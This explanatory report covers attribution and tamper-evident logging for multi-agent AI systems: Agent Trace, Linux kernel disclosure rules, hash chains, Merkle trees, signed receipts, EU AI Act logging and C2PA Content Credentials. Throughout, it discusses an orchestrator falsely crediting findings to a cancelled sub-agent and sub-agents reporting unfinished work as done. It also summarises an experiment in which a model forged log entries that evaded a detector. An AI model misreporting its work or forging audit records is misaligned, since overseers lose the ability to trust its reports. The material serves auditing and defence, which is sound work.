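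### Recording the model behind each line

Git has no field for the model that wrote a change. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an assessment by a technology consultancy, notes that "git blame" can't distinguish a person's change from an AI's. It reports early interest in a specification that the maker of the Cursor code editor proposed in January 2026 to fix this.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a record that labels ranges of lines in a file as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The record can also give the model's name, a link to the conversation that produced the code and a content hash of the lines. To look up a line, a program uses blame to find the last commit that changed it, then opens the record for that commit and finds the range containing the line.

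This lookup also follows the last-edit rule, so in the worked example it would return the second agent's model for the 20 reformatted lines. The content hash is meant to track lines that move within or between files, but it no longer matches if the spacing in those lines changes. The hash in Cursor's examples is also a type designed for speed, and someone could deliberately construct different text with the same hash.

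The larger gap for a multi-agent system is the lack of a standard field for an agent's name or ID. If the coder and the orchestrator both run on model-C, only the optional link to the conversation distinguishes their lines. "Mixed" covers human edits to AI code and AI edits to human code, but not one agent's edits to another's work. A record can also omit the model and still be valid, showing only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50.

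When an agent's script writes code, Cursor suggests in the specification saving copies of the files before and after the script runs and attributing the difference to the agent. A harness could do the same for other files. In the invented run, this could detect the chart, which a trace might miss.

Agent Trace was at version 0.1.0 in late November 2026. It leaves storage to each tool and does not yet specify how to handle merges or rebasing, which rewrites commits and gives them new IDs. Its own examples would fail a strict check because they give the version as "0.1.0", while the schema accepts only two numbers, as in "1.0". A team can use it now but will probably have to convert its records later.

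Several tools already produce records of this type. The *agent-trace CLI* follows Cursor's specification and shares its records through Git notes, which attach information to a commit without changing it. Cloning a project doesn't download the notes by default, and rebasing leaves them behind unless someone has configured Git to copy them. *agentdiff* connects to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. For each commit, it saves a signed record of the agent's name, the model, part of the prompt and the exact lines. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a format that combines the attribution of files with a record of the session that produced them.

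### Project rules on disclosing AI authorship

Some projects ask contributors to declare AI use in the commit message. The Linux kernel project adopted such a rule in 2026 and retreated from it within months.

The original rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* was to include an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and the model's version. AI agents were not allowed to add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. Only a person can certify this, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution.

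In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the agent and model names with the single word "LLM". Brauner argued that naming models gave companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. In a reply on the kernel's mailing list, Ryabitsev (2026) suggested also recording what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. A reviewer would have learned more from that than from the model's name, but it would still have been a declaration by the contributor.

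By October, developers were discussing whether to drop the requirement. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10 percent of 18,533 commits to Linux 7.3 had the line, but developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors had not heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it, so a missing line was almost no evidence that a contributor had not used AI. In July, the kernel developer Vlastimil Babka had written that nobody can enforce the rule, because a contributor who leaves out the line can deny having used AI (quoted in Stoakes, 2026).

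*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported on October 15 that the kernel's maintainers had decided to drop the AI tag requirement. Linuxiac noted a day later that prominent maintainers supported the change but that it was not yet part of the kernel. According to Posch, Linux is unusually permissive, since most open-source projects have banned or sharply restricted AI-written contributions.

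The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that they agreed to ask for this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers would see it there, but it would not be in the commit message. The post objects that if serious defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. The concern is fair, but with only a tenth of commits labelled, the old rule would seldom have given a dependable answer either.

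## Signed and tamper-evident logs

Whoever runs an agent system can usually edit its traces, provenance graphs and commit history. In the invented run, an operator could make the log match the orchestrator's summary by deleting the second researcher's cancellation and adding an entry in which that researcher returns three findings. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable.

### Hash chains

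The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on all the entries before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, uses this formula for its log. Four entries from the invented run could look like this, with h0 as a fixed starting value:

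```
r1  harness starts researcher-2               h1 = H(h0 ‖ r1)
r2  harness cancels researcher-2, no output   h2 = H(h1 ‖ r2)
r3  coder returns script a41f                 h3 = H(h2 ‖ r3)
r4  run_script returns chart e09b             h4 = H(h3 ‖ r4)
```

If someone changes r2, the stored h2 no longer matches it. Correcting h2 makes h3 wrong, so the forger has to recompute every later hash, which a computer can do almost instantly. The chain therefore exposes a full rewrite only if someone else has a copy of a later hash from the original log. If an auditor saved h4 (the head, or latest hash) on the day of the run, nobody could feasibly produce a different log that ends in the same hash.

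Two programs may write the same entry with its fields in a different order, which gives a different hash, so loggers convert each entry to a standard form before hashing it. The chain also has to list events one after another, even when they happen at the same time, as when both researchers started at second 8. Its order therefore shows the sequence in which the logger received events, not which events caused others.

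In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides what agents may do, the log's chain covers a hash of each entry's content. The operator can therefore erase the content, including any sensitive text, after the retention period and still verify the chain.

### Secret keys and public keys

Anyone can compute a plain hash chain, so an intruder who can write to the log can also recompute the chain. If the hashes use a secret key, only someone with the key can recompute it.

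An HMAC is a hash computed with a secret key. An auditor needs the same key to check it, and anyone with that key can also write new entries that pass the check. If the operator and the auditor later disagree about an entry, a court can't tell which of them wrote it. A public-key signature avoids this problem because the harness never shares its private key, and nobody can forge a signature with the public key.

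The compliance tool agent-bom uses an HMAC chain for its own action history and public-key signatures for the reports it exports, according to its *Audit Chain vs Compliance Signing*. A report's signature shows that nobody has changed the report since the export, but anyone with the HMAC key could have changed the log before then.

A public-key signature does not stop the key's owner from rewriting the log. An operator can edit a record, recompute the chain and sign it again, and the new log will pass every check. But if a customer kept the earlier signed head, the two signatures prove that the operator signed two different histories. Two HMACs would not prove this to a third party if the customer also had the key.

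### Merkle trees

To prove that a hash chain contains one entry, the operator has to supply all the later entries too, because the head depends on them. For the second of 1,024 entries, that means 1,022 more, and some may concern other customers' work. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries:

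```
                root = H(AB ‖ CD)
               /                 \
      AB = H(A ‖ B)         CD = H(C ‖ D)
       /       \              /       \
      A         B            C         D
```

A, B, C and D are the hashes of the entries, and AB is the hash of A and B together. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, D and AB. The customer hashes the entry to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, and hashes AB with CD to compute a root. If it matches a root that the customer trusts, the entry is in the log.

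This inclusion proof needs one sibling hash for each level of the tree. For a log of 1,024 (2¹⁰) entries, that is 10 SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes. Doubling the log adds one more hash, or 32 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies these logs to agents, cites a proof size of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

The logger signs the root, so one signature covers every entry in the tree. The root changes as the log grows, so a consistency proof, another short list of hashes, shows that the new log still begins with all the old entries in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof for billions of certificates.

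### Who should sign

A signature is informative only about the parts of the run that the signer could observe. In the table, "runtime" means the program that runs one agent.

| Signer | What the signature can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent's runtime | This message left the first researcher's program | Adds little if the harness also has the key |
| Harness | Which calls it made and what came back | The harness can omit or alter entries before signing |
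| Orchestrator's runtime | The orchestrator produced this summary | Covers all twelve claims, true or false |
| Outside witness | The log had this head at this time | The witness doesn't observe the run |

The sub-agent's runtime is the best party to sign an output to establish authorship, because it can sign the text before the harness or the orchestrator handles it. The harness should sign its own record of the calls, and a witness should sign the head of the log. If one program runs all the agents, separate signing keys for the sub-agents provide little protection, because anyone who controls that program can use every key.

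The signature should cover the run ID, the agent's ID, the model's name and a hash of the task message as well as the output. If the first researcher's runtime signed only its findings, someone could present the same findings and signature as the result of another run. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar link for delegated work. Each event in a sub-agent's log would name the agent that requested the work and include the hash of the request's entry in that agent's log, so an auditor could follow a task from one log to the other.

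### False entries

A log can pass verification even if its entries were false when they were written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and then made the tool write false entries. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

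Signing messages at the source helps catch false entries introduced later. If the first researcher's runtime signs its findings, the orchestrator can't alter them and pass off the altered version as the original. But the signature doesn't cover a paraphrase, so someone still has to compare the report with the signed message. Signing also doesn't help when the source is wrong. The four blocked sub-agents in Claude Fast's session could have put valid signatures on their false reports of finished work.

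The harness can also alter information before it reaches the source. In another of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the harness changed a failing test's output to a pass before either the model or the log received it. A separate log of the model's traffic contained the same false output. The researchers had also logged the processes on the machine, including each test's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. These codes revealed the false output in all 11 runs in which the harness had a failing result to change.

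### Events that nobody logged

SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omits events from its log even when no one tampers with it. It accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found unlogged rejections, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, although each log looked complete.

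Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signing a log can't show whether the agent left actions out of it. Suppose an agent sends three emails, only two of which a person approved, and leaves the unapproved one out of its log. The log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the two approved emails, so no check that uses only the log can establish that a person approved every email sent. Signatures and outside copies of the log's head don't help, because they would also be identical.

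Disproving such a claim takes less evidence, since one unapproved email is enough. But a missing approval is evidence only if the log of approvals is complete. Likewise, the harness's log must be complete to disprove the orchestrator's three claims about the second researcher.

Sequence numbers expose some omissions. If the log goes from entry 41 to entry 43, someone removed entry 42 or the logger failed to save it. aiAuthZ's verifier reports such gaps separately from broken hashes. But a logger that skips an event before numbering it leaves no gap, and an operator who controls the log can remove an entry and renumber the rest.

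Paired receipts require signatures from both the harness and the sub-agent's runtime. The harness signs an entry when it sends a task, and the runtime signs one receipt when the task arrives and another when it returns an output. If the harness later deletes its record of the call, the sub-agent's receipts remain. In the invented run, the second researcher might have a receipt for the task but would have none for an output, which would be strong evidence against the three findings. An operator who controls both sides can delete both sets of records. A crash can also leave a receipt missing, so an unmatched entry is a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering.

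Dai and colleagues tested a more general version of this idea. They kept a second log outside the harness. This log recorded all the harness's traffic with the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. Software then compared the two logs. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the second log, and had invented or altered anything that appeared only in its own log.

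The researchers wrote the rules for this comparison before they collected the test runs with GPT-5.5. On those runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. The number of wrongly flagged logs fell to 1 only after the researchers had seen the logs and added exemptions to the rules.

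Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. It failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log. The researchers then changed the rules so that each sentence in the second log could account for only one in the harness's log, and the model failed in 50 new attempts.

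The method is well suited to detecting invented contributions, because a finding credited to the second researcher should have come from a model's reply. But the tests used five coding tools on short tasks and didn't measure whether work was credited to the right sub-agent. The second log would need a separate connection or credential for each agent to tell one sub-agent's replies from another's. It also has to be outside the control of anyone who might alter the first log. Dai and colleagues checked their second log against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched exactly.

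### Different logs for different readers

An operator can keep two versions of a log and show a different one to each reader. One version might credit the findings to the first researcher and the other to the second. Both have valid chains and signatures, so neither reader can detect the discrepancy alone.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by creating forked logs, which share a beginning and then diverge. They also edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

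| Change to the log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With roots published outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, because there was no later hash to check it against. The high figures in the first two columns depend on a weak attacker, who apparently changed entries without recomputing the hashes that followed. An operator could recompute them, so the last row is more informative. Each forked log in that row was internally valid and was detected only through the published roots.

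One way to anchor a log, meaning to fix its state with a party outside the operator's control, is to have it timestamped. Under the RFC 3161 standard, a timestamp authority signs the log's hash together with the time. This shows that the log existed by then and wasn't written later and backdated. But the authority signs any hash it receives, so an operator could get timestamps for both versions of a forked log.

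To detect a fork, readers must compare what they received or rely on a witness that accepts only one history. A witness stores the log's head at regular intervals and checks that each new version extends the last. It needs to be independent because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires trusting the operator. The operator can also rewrite entries added since the witness last stored a head, so longer intervals leave more of the log unprotected. If the log records one event per second and the operator publishes a new root on time every 100 events, at most about 100 seconds of entries can be rewritten.

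Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing on a blockchain means readers don't have to agree on a witness in advance, but they need to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator. The researchers consider it worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations with no neutral party in common. For an internal audit, they recommend a hash chain on storage that doesn't allow changes, which seems enough for most questions about who wrote a report.

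### Attesting an agent's artifact

Software companies already sign statements about how they built a program, so customers can check that nobody tampered with it before delivery. In-toto provides a common format for these statements, which identify a file by its hash. SLSA defines what a statement about a build should contain and sets levels of protection for the build process. Sigstore lets developers sign with short-lived certificates tied to an existing login, and records the signatures in a public log.

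A harness could use the same tools for the chart in the invented run. In simplified form, the attestation would contain:

```
subject     chart, SHA-256 e09b…
made by     run_script, started by the coder on model-C
inputs      script, SHA-256 a41f…
run         trace ID and span ID
signed by   the harness
```

Anyone who receives the chart can hash it, compare the hash with the attestation's subject and check the signature. The attestation for the script would list the coder's model call and the findings the coder received, so a reader could trace the chart back step by step. An attestation is a separate record and can get lost when the file moves, whereas Content Credentials can place signed data inside the file.

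SLSA's standard fields describe a build platform and its inputs but not an agent's role or model, so the harness would have to add those as parameters or define its own type of statement. At SLSA's stricter build levels, the steps of a build must not have access to the key that signs the statement. This rule would be just as useful in an agent system, where it means keeping the key away from both the models and the coder's scripts.

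Supply-chain tools also expect a sequence of steps, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), whereas an agent's run branches and varies from one attempt to the next. A verifier can check a build against a plan written in advance, but an orchestrator decides most of its steps during the run. NovaFabric instead packages the record of a whole session and signs it in the envelope format that in-toto introduced. It then adds an outside timestamp and enters the package in a Merkle log. This protects the record without requiring the run to follow a plan.

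In June 2026, the IETF published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which defines a more general architecture called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. An issuer, such as the company that runs the harness, signs a statement about an artifact and sends the statement to a transparency service. If the statement meets the service's rules, the service adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt, which proves that the statement is in the log. Anyone can check the receipt offline.

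The document covers software supply chains but allows other uses, and the statement can have any content, even encrypted content. If the operator registered one statement crediting the chart to the coder and another crediting it to a researcher, an auditor could find both in the same log. Birkholz and colleagues write that SCITT's transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable."

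Several people have proposed signed receipts specifically for agents. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes one that records whether an agent was allowed to use a tool, which tool it was and who decided. Such a receipt could show that someone allowed the coder to run its script, but not that the coder wrote it. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another individual proposal to the IETF, lists several overlapping drafts, so a team that adopts one now may have to switch later.

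### Two agent logging projects

Halo-record is an open-source package that records each tool call, model call, data access or approval as an entry in a hash chain. Its developer, Brian Kuan, intends it for companies whose customers ask what an agent did with their data. The package hashes and summarises the inputs, so the original text never enters the log. It can also import OpenTelemetry spans, and it labels each entry with how it was collected. The label matters because adding a span to the chain doesn't correct a wrong agent name.

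Verification requires no key, so an operator can delete entries and rebuild a valid chain. The documentation for halo-record acknowledges this and recommends a witness, which receives only the number of entries and the latest hash. A witness can expose the deletion of entries it has already counted, but it can't detect an action that never entered the log, so the documentation goes too far in describing the result as proof of completeness. Adoption is at an early stage. Kuan told Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, that most users were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

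Bernstein, which coordinates coding agents, comes closer to recording authorship. Bernstein's *Artifact lineage trail* describes an entry for each file an agent writes. It contains:

- the file's path, hash and the range of lines or bytes written
- the agent's ID and the run's ID
- the model, and a hash of the prompt
- the files the agent read
- the cost and the time

With Bernstein, a developer can enter a filename and line number to find the agent, model and prompt behind that line, then trace back through the inputs. Bernstein can therefore distinguish agents that share a model, unlike Cursor's Agent Trace format. But it creates the entries for this lookup when an agent edits a file with a patch tool. The coder's script wrote the chart directly to disk, so the chart might have no entry. Bernstein's basic records also cover only one run at a time.

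Bernstein protects its log entries with an HMAC chain. The orchestration program reads the HMAC key from a file at startup, so anyone who can read that file can forge entries. For outside auditors, Bernstein can export a set of records in an envelope with a public-key signature. Bernstein's *Regulator-class lineage (schema v2)* also describes an optional signature on each entry, made with a key the customer controls. If the customer also runs the software, an outsider still has to trust the customer.

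A newer format keeps a separate chain for each sub-agent's run (a child run), and the parent's log refers to that chain by hash. According to Bernstein, verification fails if a child's log is missing. However, it can't detect a child run that the parent never logged.

This protection adds little time or storage per event. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, their full system took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Roughly one event in 100 took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the system was preparing a root for publication. These tests used simulated events, but a small trial with real coding-agent traces showed the same pattern. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before it runs. In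 the invented run, the model calls took many seconds, so nobody would notice either delay.

### How common protected records are

Other researchers have found much the same lack of tamper-evident and attested traces as Wang and colleagues did. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, and one of those added a checksum that the framework computed itself. A language model made these judgments, and a second model from another company also found no framework that kept an independently checkable record.

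Several systems described in 2026 do offer protection:

| System or work | What the log covers | What an outsider can check against |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Agent actions, including delegation | Roots on a public blockchain |
| *NovaFabric* | A whole agent session | A signature and an outside timestamp |
| *aiAuthZ* | Decisions about what agents may do | A log head, if the operator stores it outside |
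| halo-record | Tool calls, model calls and approvals | A count and log head held by a witness |
| Bernstein | Files that agents write | An optional public-key signature |

Dai and colleagues also point to Dapr, a system for running distributed programs, which added tamper detection for its workflow histories in June 2026 but leaves it off by default. The survey's finding therefore applies to the systems it reviewed but no longer to the whole field. Still, several of the newer systems are prototypes or small projects, and a team using a popular framework will probably have to add protection itself.

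These systems differ in how much of a trace they sign, a question Wang and colleagues raise. Signing only the trace's structure (the steps, their links and their order) could expose a deleted or reordered step without revealing any prompts. To show which agent and model produced each output, the structure should also include their names and a hash of the output. Without the hash, someone could swap the text behind a correctly signed step.

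### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." throughout their lifetime. The logs must support traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. They must record events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after release, and monitor its operation.

Article 12 sets specific minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

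The article doesn't mention sub-agents, and it doesn't require logs to identify the agent or model behind each output, or to be signed or tamper-evident. A provider might still need to identify agents to achieve appropriate traceability, for example if one sub-agent screens job applicants and another only formats the results. That is an interpretation of a general requirement, and in other cases a log of the system as a whole might be enough.

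These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems used in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the Annex III duties, which would have started on August 2, 2026. Article 12 would probably not apply to a multi-agent system that only writes market reports, because such a system would probably not be high-risk.

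Technical standards may become more specific. As of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The IETF working group's document on agent identity, which replaced Kasselman and colleagues' draft, already requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao notes that this requirement creates no legal duty, and that the document's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

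## Content Credentials attached to the output

Content Credentials are signed provenance records that can be embedded in a file. A signed log, by contrast, stays with whoever keeps it when people forward the report, copy from it or post it online. Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. C2PA first worked mainly on photos, audio and video, but the standard now also covers documents, text and data.

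### The parts of a manifest

In its specification, C2PA calls one signed record a manifest. Most of a manifest consists of assertions, which are labelled statements about the file, such as a thumbnail or a camera's model. The list of actions, the ingredients and the binding to the file's bytes are all assertions. If the harness in the invented run wrote a manifest for the chart, it would contain:

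| Part | What it holds | For the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What happened to the file, and which software did it | "Created" by the "run_script" step |
| Ingredients | Earlier files that went into this one | The coder's script |
| Hard binding | A hash of the file's bytes | SHA-256 e09b… |
| Claim | A hash of each assertion, and the name of the software that wrote the manifest | The harness's name and version |
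| Claim signature | A digital signature on the claim | Made with the harness's key |

If someone changes the list of actions, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they correct the claim too, the signature no longer verifies. The hash in the hard binding can't cover the whole file, because the manifest sits inside the file and isn't finished until the software signs it, so the software skips a stated range of bytes, called an exclusion range, when computing the hash.

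According to C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard manifest must record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. For a video that a model generates from a prompt, the "created" action also carries a standard code for AI-generated media. When someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one.

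### Supported formats

The current version of the specification is 2.5, from October 9, 2026. It supports most formats that a team of agents is likely to produce:

| Type of file | Examples |
|---|---|
| Documents | PDF, EPUB, Microsoft Office and OpenDocument files |
| Text | Plain text, Markdown, HTML |
| Data | JSON Lines, Apache Parquet |
| Media | JPEG, PNG, SVG, MP4, WAV, MP3 |
| AI models | ONNX, SafeTensors |

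Plain text has no hidden area for a manifest. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from December 2025, solved this with Unicode characters that don't appear on screen. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes how software appends them to the text. Source code can instead carry a visible block inside a comment, so the coder's script could carry its own manifest and still run. The software library *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.0* lists the comment styles for languages including JavaScript, C++ and SQL.

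### The report's history as ingredients

Suppose that the harness signs a manifest for each sub-agent's artifact as soon as it has the artifact, then lists those artifacts as ingredients of whatever uses them. The finished report could then carry this history:

```
report              created: orchestrator, model-C
│                   chart placed: PDF exporter
├─ findings         input       created: researcher-1, model-B
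└─ chart            component   created: run_script, for the coder
   └─ script        input       created: coder, model-C
      └─ findings   input       same manifest as above
```

The standard distinguishes component ingredients, which appear in the new file, from input ingredients, which a process used to make the file. The chart is a component because it appears in the report, and the findings are an input because the orchestrator rewrote them. The harness copies the ingredients' manifests into the PDF, so a reader can trace the chart back to the first researcher without access to the company's logs.

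Each action can name the software that performed it, and the harness could put the sub-agent's name there. The model needs a separate entry, and C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) announces an "AI disclosure" assertion for this purpose. Google's published code for that assertion requires the type of model but makes its name and identifier optional. A type such as "c2pa.types.model.onnx" indicates only the model's file format. To be useful for authorship, the assertion should name the model that answered, which for the findings is the fallback. Few AI services seem to provide a model name yet, though Black Forest Labs' Flux does.

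The harness can also record the run ID and each agent's ID in custom assertions labelled with the company's domain name. Ordinary verification software may not display these assertions.

A claim has two lists of assertions. The signer vouches for those in the "created" list, while the "gathered" list holds statements that the signing software received from elsewhere. According to *Writing assertions and actions*, by the Content Authenticity Initiative (the Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard), gathered assertions are part of the claim but are not attributed to the signer. In a multi-agent system, the harness can list the calls it observed as created assertions and the orchestrator's twelve attributions as gathered ones. If it put the orchestrator's attributions in the created list, the company would be vouching for the false attribution of three findings to the second researcher.

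An assertion in a credential can also mark part of a file, such as a paragraph or an area of an image, to identify what a particular step changed. If the coder had written the report's appendix and nobody had edited it since, the manifest could credit those paragraphs to the coder. Marking regions would not help with the main text, because the orchestrator wrote every paragraph of it.

The second researcher returned nothing, so the report would have no ingredient from it. That is consistent with the trace, but a missing ingredient, like a missing span, is weak evidence on its own. C2PA recommends that signers declare whether their list of actions is complete, but even a complete list of actions on the report would omit a cancelled call that contributed nothing to it.

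### When only the last application signs

Signing the report once, at the end, is much simpler. The program that exports the PDF could write a manifest with one "created" action, its own name and the code for AI-generated media. Anyone checking the file would find a valid signature from the exporter and learn that AI made the report, but the file would not identify the researchers, the coder or the fallback model.

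C2PA's rules allow this as long as the exporter's statements are accurate. The specification recommends but does not require that software copy the ingredients' manifests into the new file. If the sub-agents return ordinary unsigned text, the exporter has no manifests to copy.

A single signature is enough for a reader who only wants to know which company issued the report and whether the text has changed. It also reveals less about the company's prompts and suppliers. But it doesn't identify the chart's author, and adding the ingredients later would mean relying on the harness's logs.

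### What a verifier learns

To verify the report, a tool first checks the signature on the claim. It then hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash stored in the claim, and hashes the PDF and compares the result with the hash stored in the hard binding. If all three checks pass, the holder of the signing key signed this manifest, and nobody has since changed the bytes that the hard binding covers.

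The tool can also check the signatures on the ingredients' manifests. It can't check the ingredients' hard bindings without the original files, because the PDF contains the manifest for the first researcher's findings but not the findings themselves. A reader who doesn't have those files has to rely on the harness, which validates each ingredient's manifest when it adds the ingredient and records the result.

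As with a signed log, these checks can't establish that the history is true. They also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) concludes that trust in the content depends on how much the reader trusts the signer.

An honest signer can also have faulty software. In 2025, a flaw in Nikon's Z6III camera let users combine an inauthentic image with a genuine photo and get a valid signature on the result. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates.

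*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, argues that even its protection against changes to the file is weak, because someone can alter bytes in an exclusion range without a validator detecting it. It says validators should detect a change to any part of the file, including metadata outside the manifest. C2PA does tell signers to include that metadata in the hash where possible, and to make sure that changes to excluded bytes can't affect how software reads the file, but readers can't easily tell whether a signer followed this advice. The paper also criticizes promotional material for overstating what the technology does, since C2PA did not design it to determine authenticity.

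### Trust lists and identities

Anyone can create a key and sign a manifest with it, so a verifier also needs to know whose key it is. The signer attaches a certificate from an outside authority. C2PA publishes a list of authorities that issue certificates for hardware and software products. If the signature and hashes pass but the certificate doesn't lead back to a listed authority, the manifest is valid but not trusted.

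OpenAI and Google have certificates that lead back to this list. Anthropic added Content Credentials to Claude in September 2026, but as of early December its certificates apparently did not lead back to the list. A company that builds its own harness could apply to C2PA's conformance program, which opened to the public in October 2025. It could also ask its customers to add its certificate to the list in their own verification software. This seems more practical if only a few customers receive the reports.

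Certificates expire, so the signer should get a trusted timestamp when it signs, to show that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Without a timestamp, the report's manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires or the authority revokes it.

The certificate identifies a product or its maker, not a sub-agent. If the harness signs for all the agents, every manifest in the report's history has the same signer, and only the actions and custom assertions distinguish the coder from the first researcher. Since version 2.0, the assertions that C2PA itself defines have not identified people either.

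The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an addition to Content Credentials that lets someone prove control of a digital identity and state what they did. The group has since released version 1.2 of its specification, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Ana could use this mechanism to show that she reviewed the report, separately from the harness's signature. A sub-agent with its own credential could perhaps use it too, though the credential still wouldn't identify the model.

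### Removing sensitive details

Ingredients can expose information that the company wants to keep private. The manifest for the first researcher's findings might include the researcher's prompt, and the prompt might name a client. When the harness adds the findings to the report as an ingredient, it can redact the assertion containing the prompt, which means deleting it from the copied manifest. The new claim has to list what the harness removed. Because the list includes the assertion's label, a reader can see what type of information is missing but not its contents.

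Software is not allowed to redact an ingredient's actions or its hard binding. The company could therefore remove the prompt but not the action that names the first researcher. It could also redact the link to an earlier ingredient, such as the search results behind the findings. The manifest for those results would then disappear from the file too, unless something else in the file still referred to it.

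These rules protect readers only if the signer follows them. A company that wanted to hide the first researcher's involvement could leave the findings out of the report's ingredients from the start, and the manifest would contain no record of a removal.

### How often credentials survive

A manifest is easy to lose. Taking a screenshot of the chart creates a new image without one, and many programs discard the manifest when they resize or compress a file. Copying a paragraph from a plain-text report leaves behind the invisible characters at the end that hold the manifest. Even if someone copied those too, the hash would not match the paragraph, because it covers the whole report.

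The best measurements of whether Content Credentials survive uploading come from social media. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and none preserved the manifest. The Post's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes the system as voluntary and useless unless platforms implement it.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run on September 21, 2026. The researchers used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to four platforms. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of AI generation, such as Content Credentials, simpler metadata or an invisible watermark. A day later, the researchers checked which posts had an automatic AI label.

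| Platform | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 |
| X | 17 | 7 |
| Total | 59 | 36 |

TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it missed both files from OpenAI's tools, even though the files had valid Content Credentials. YouTube missed the OpenAI video. In March, the news outlet Indicator had found that YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content the outlet uploaded, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Rijsbosch and colleagues tried only one OpenAI video on YouTube, so their result doesn't show that YouTube got worse.

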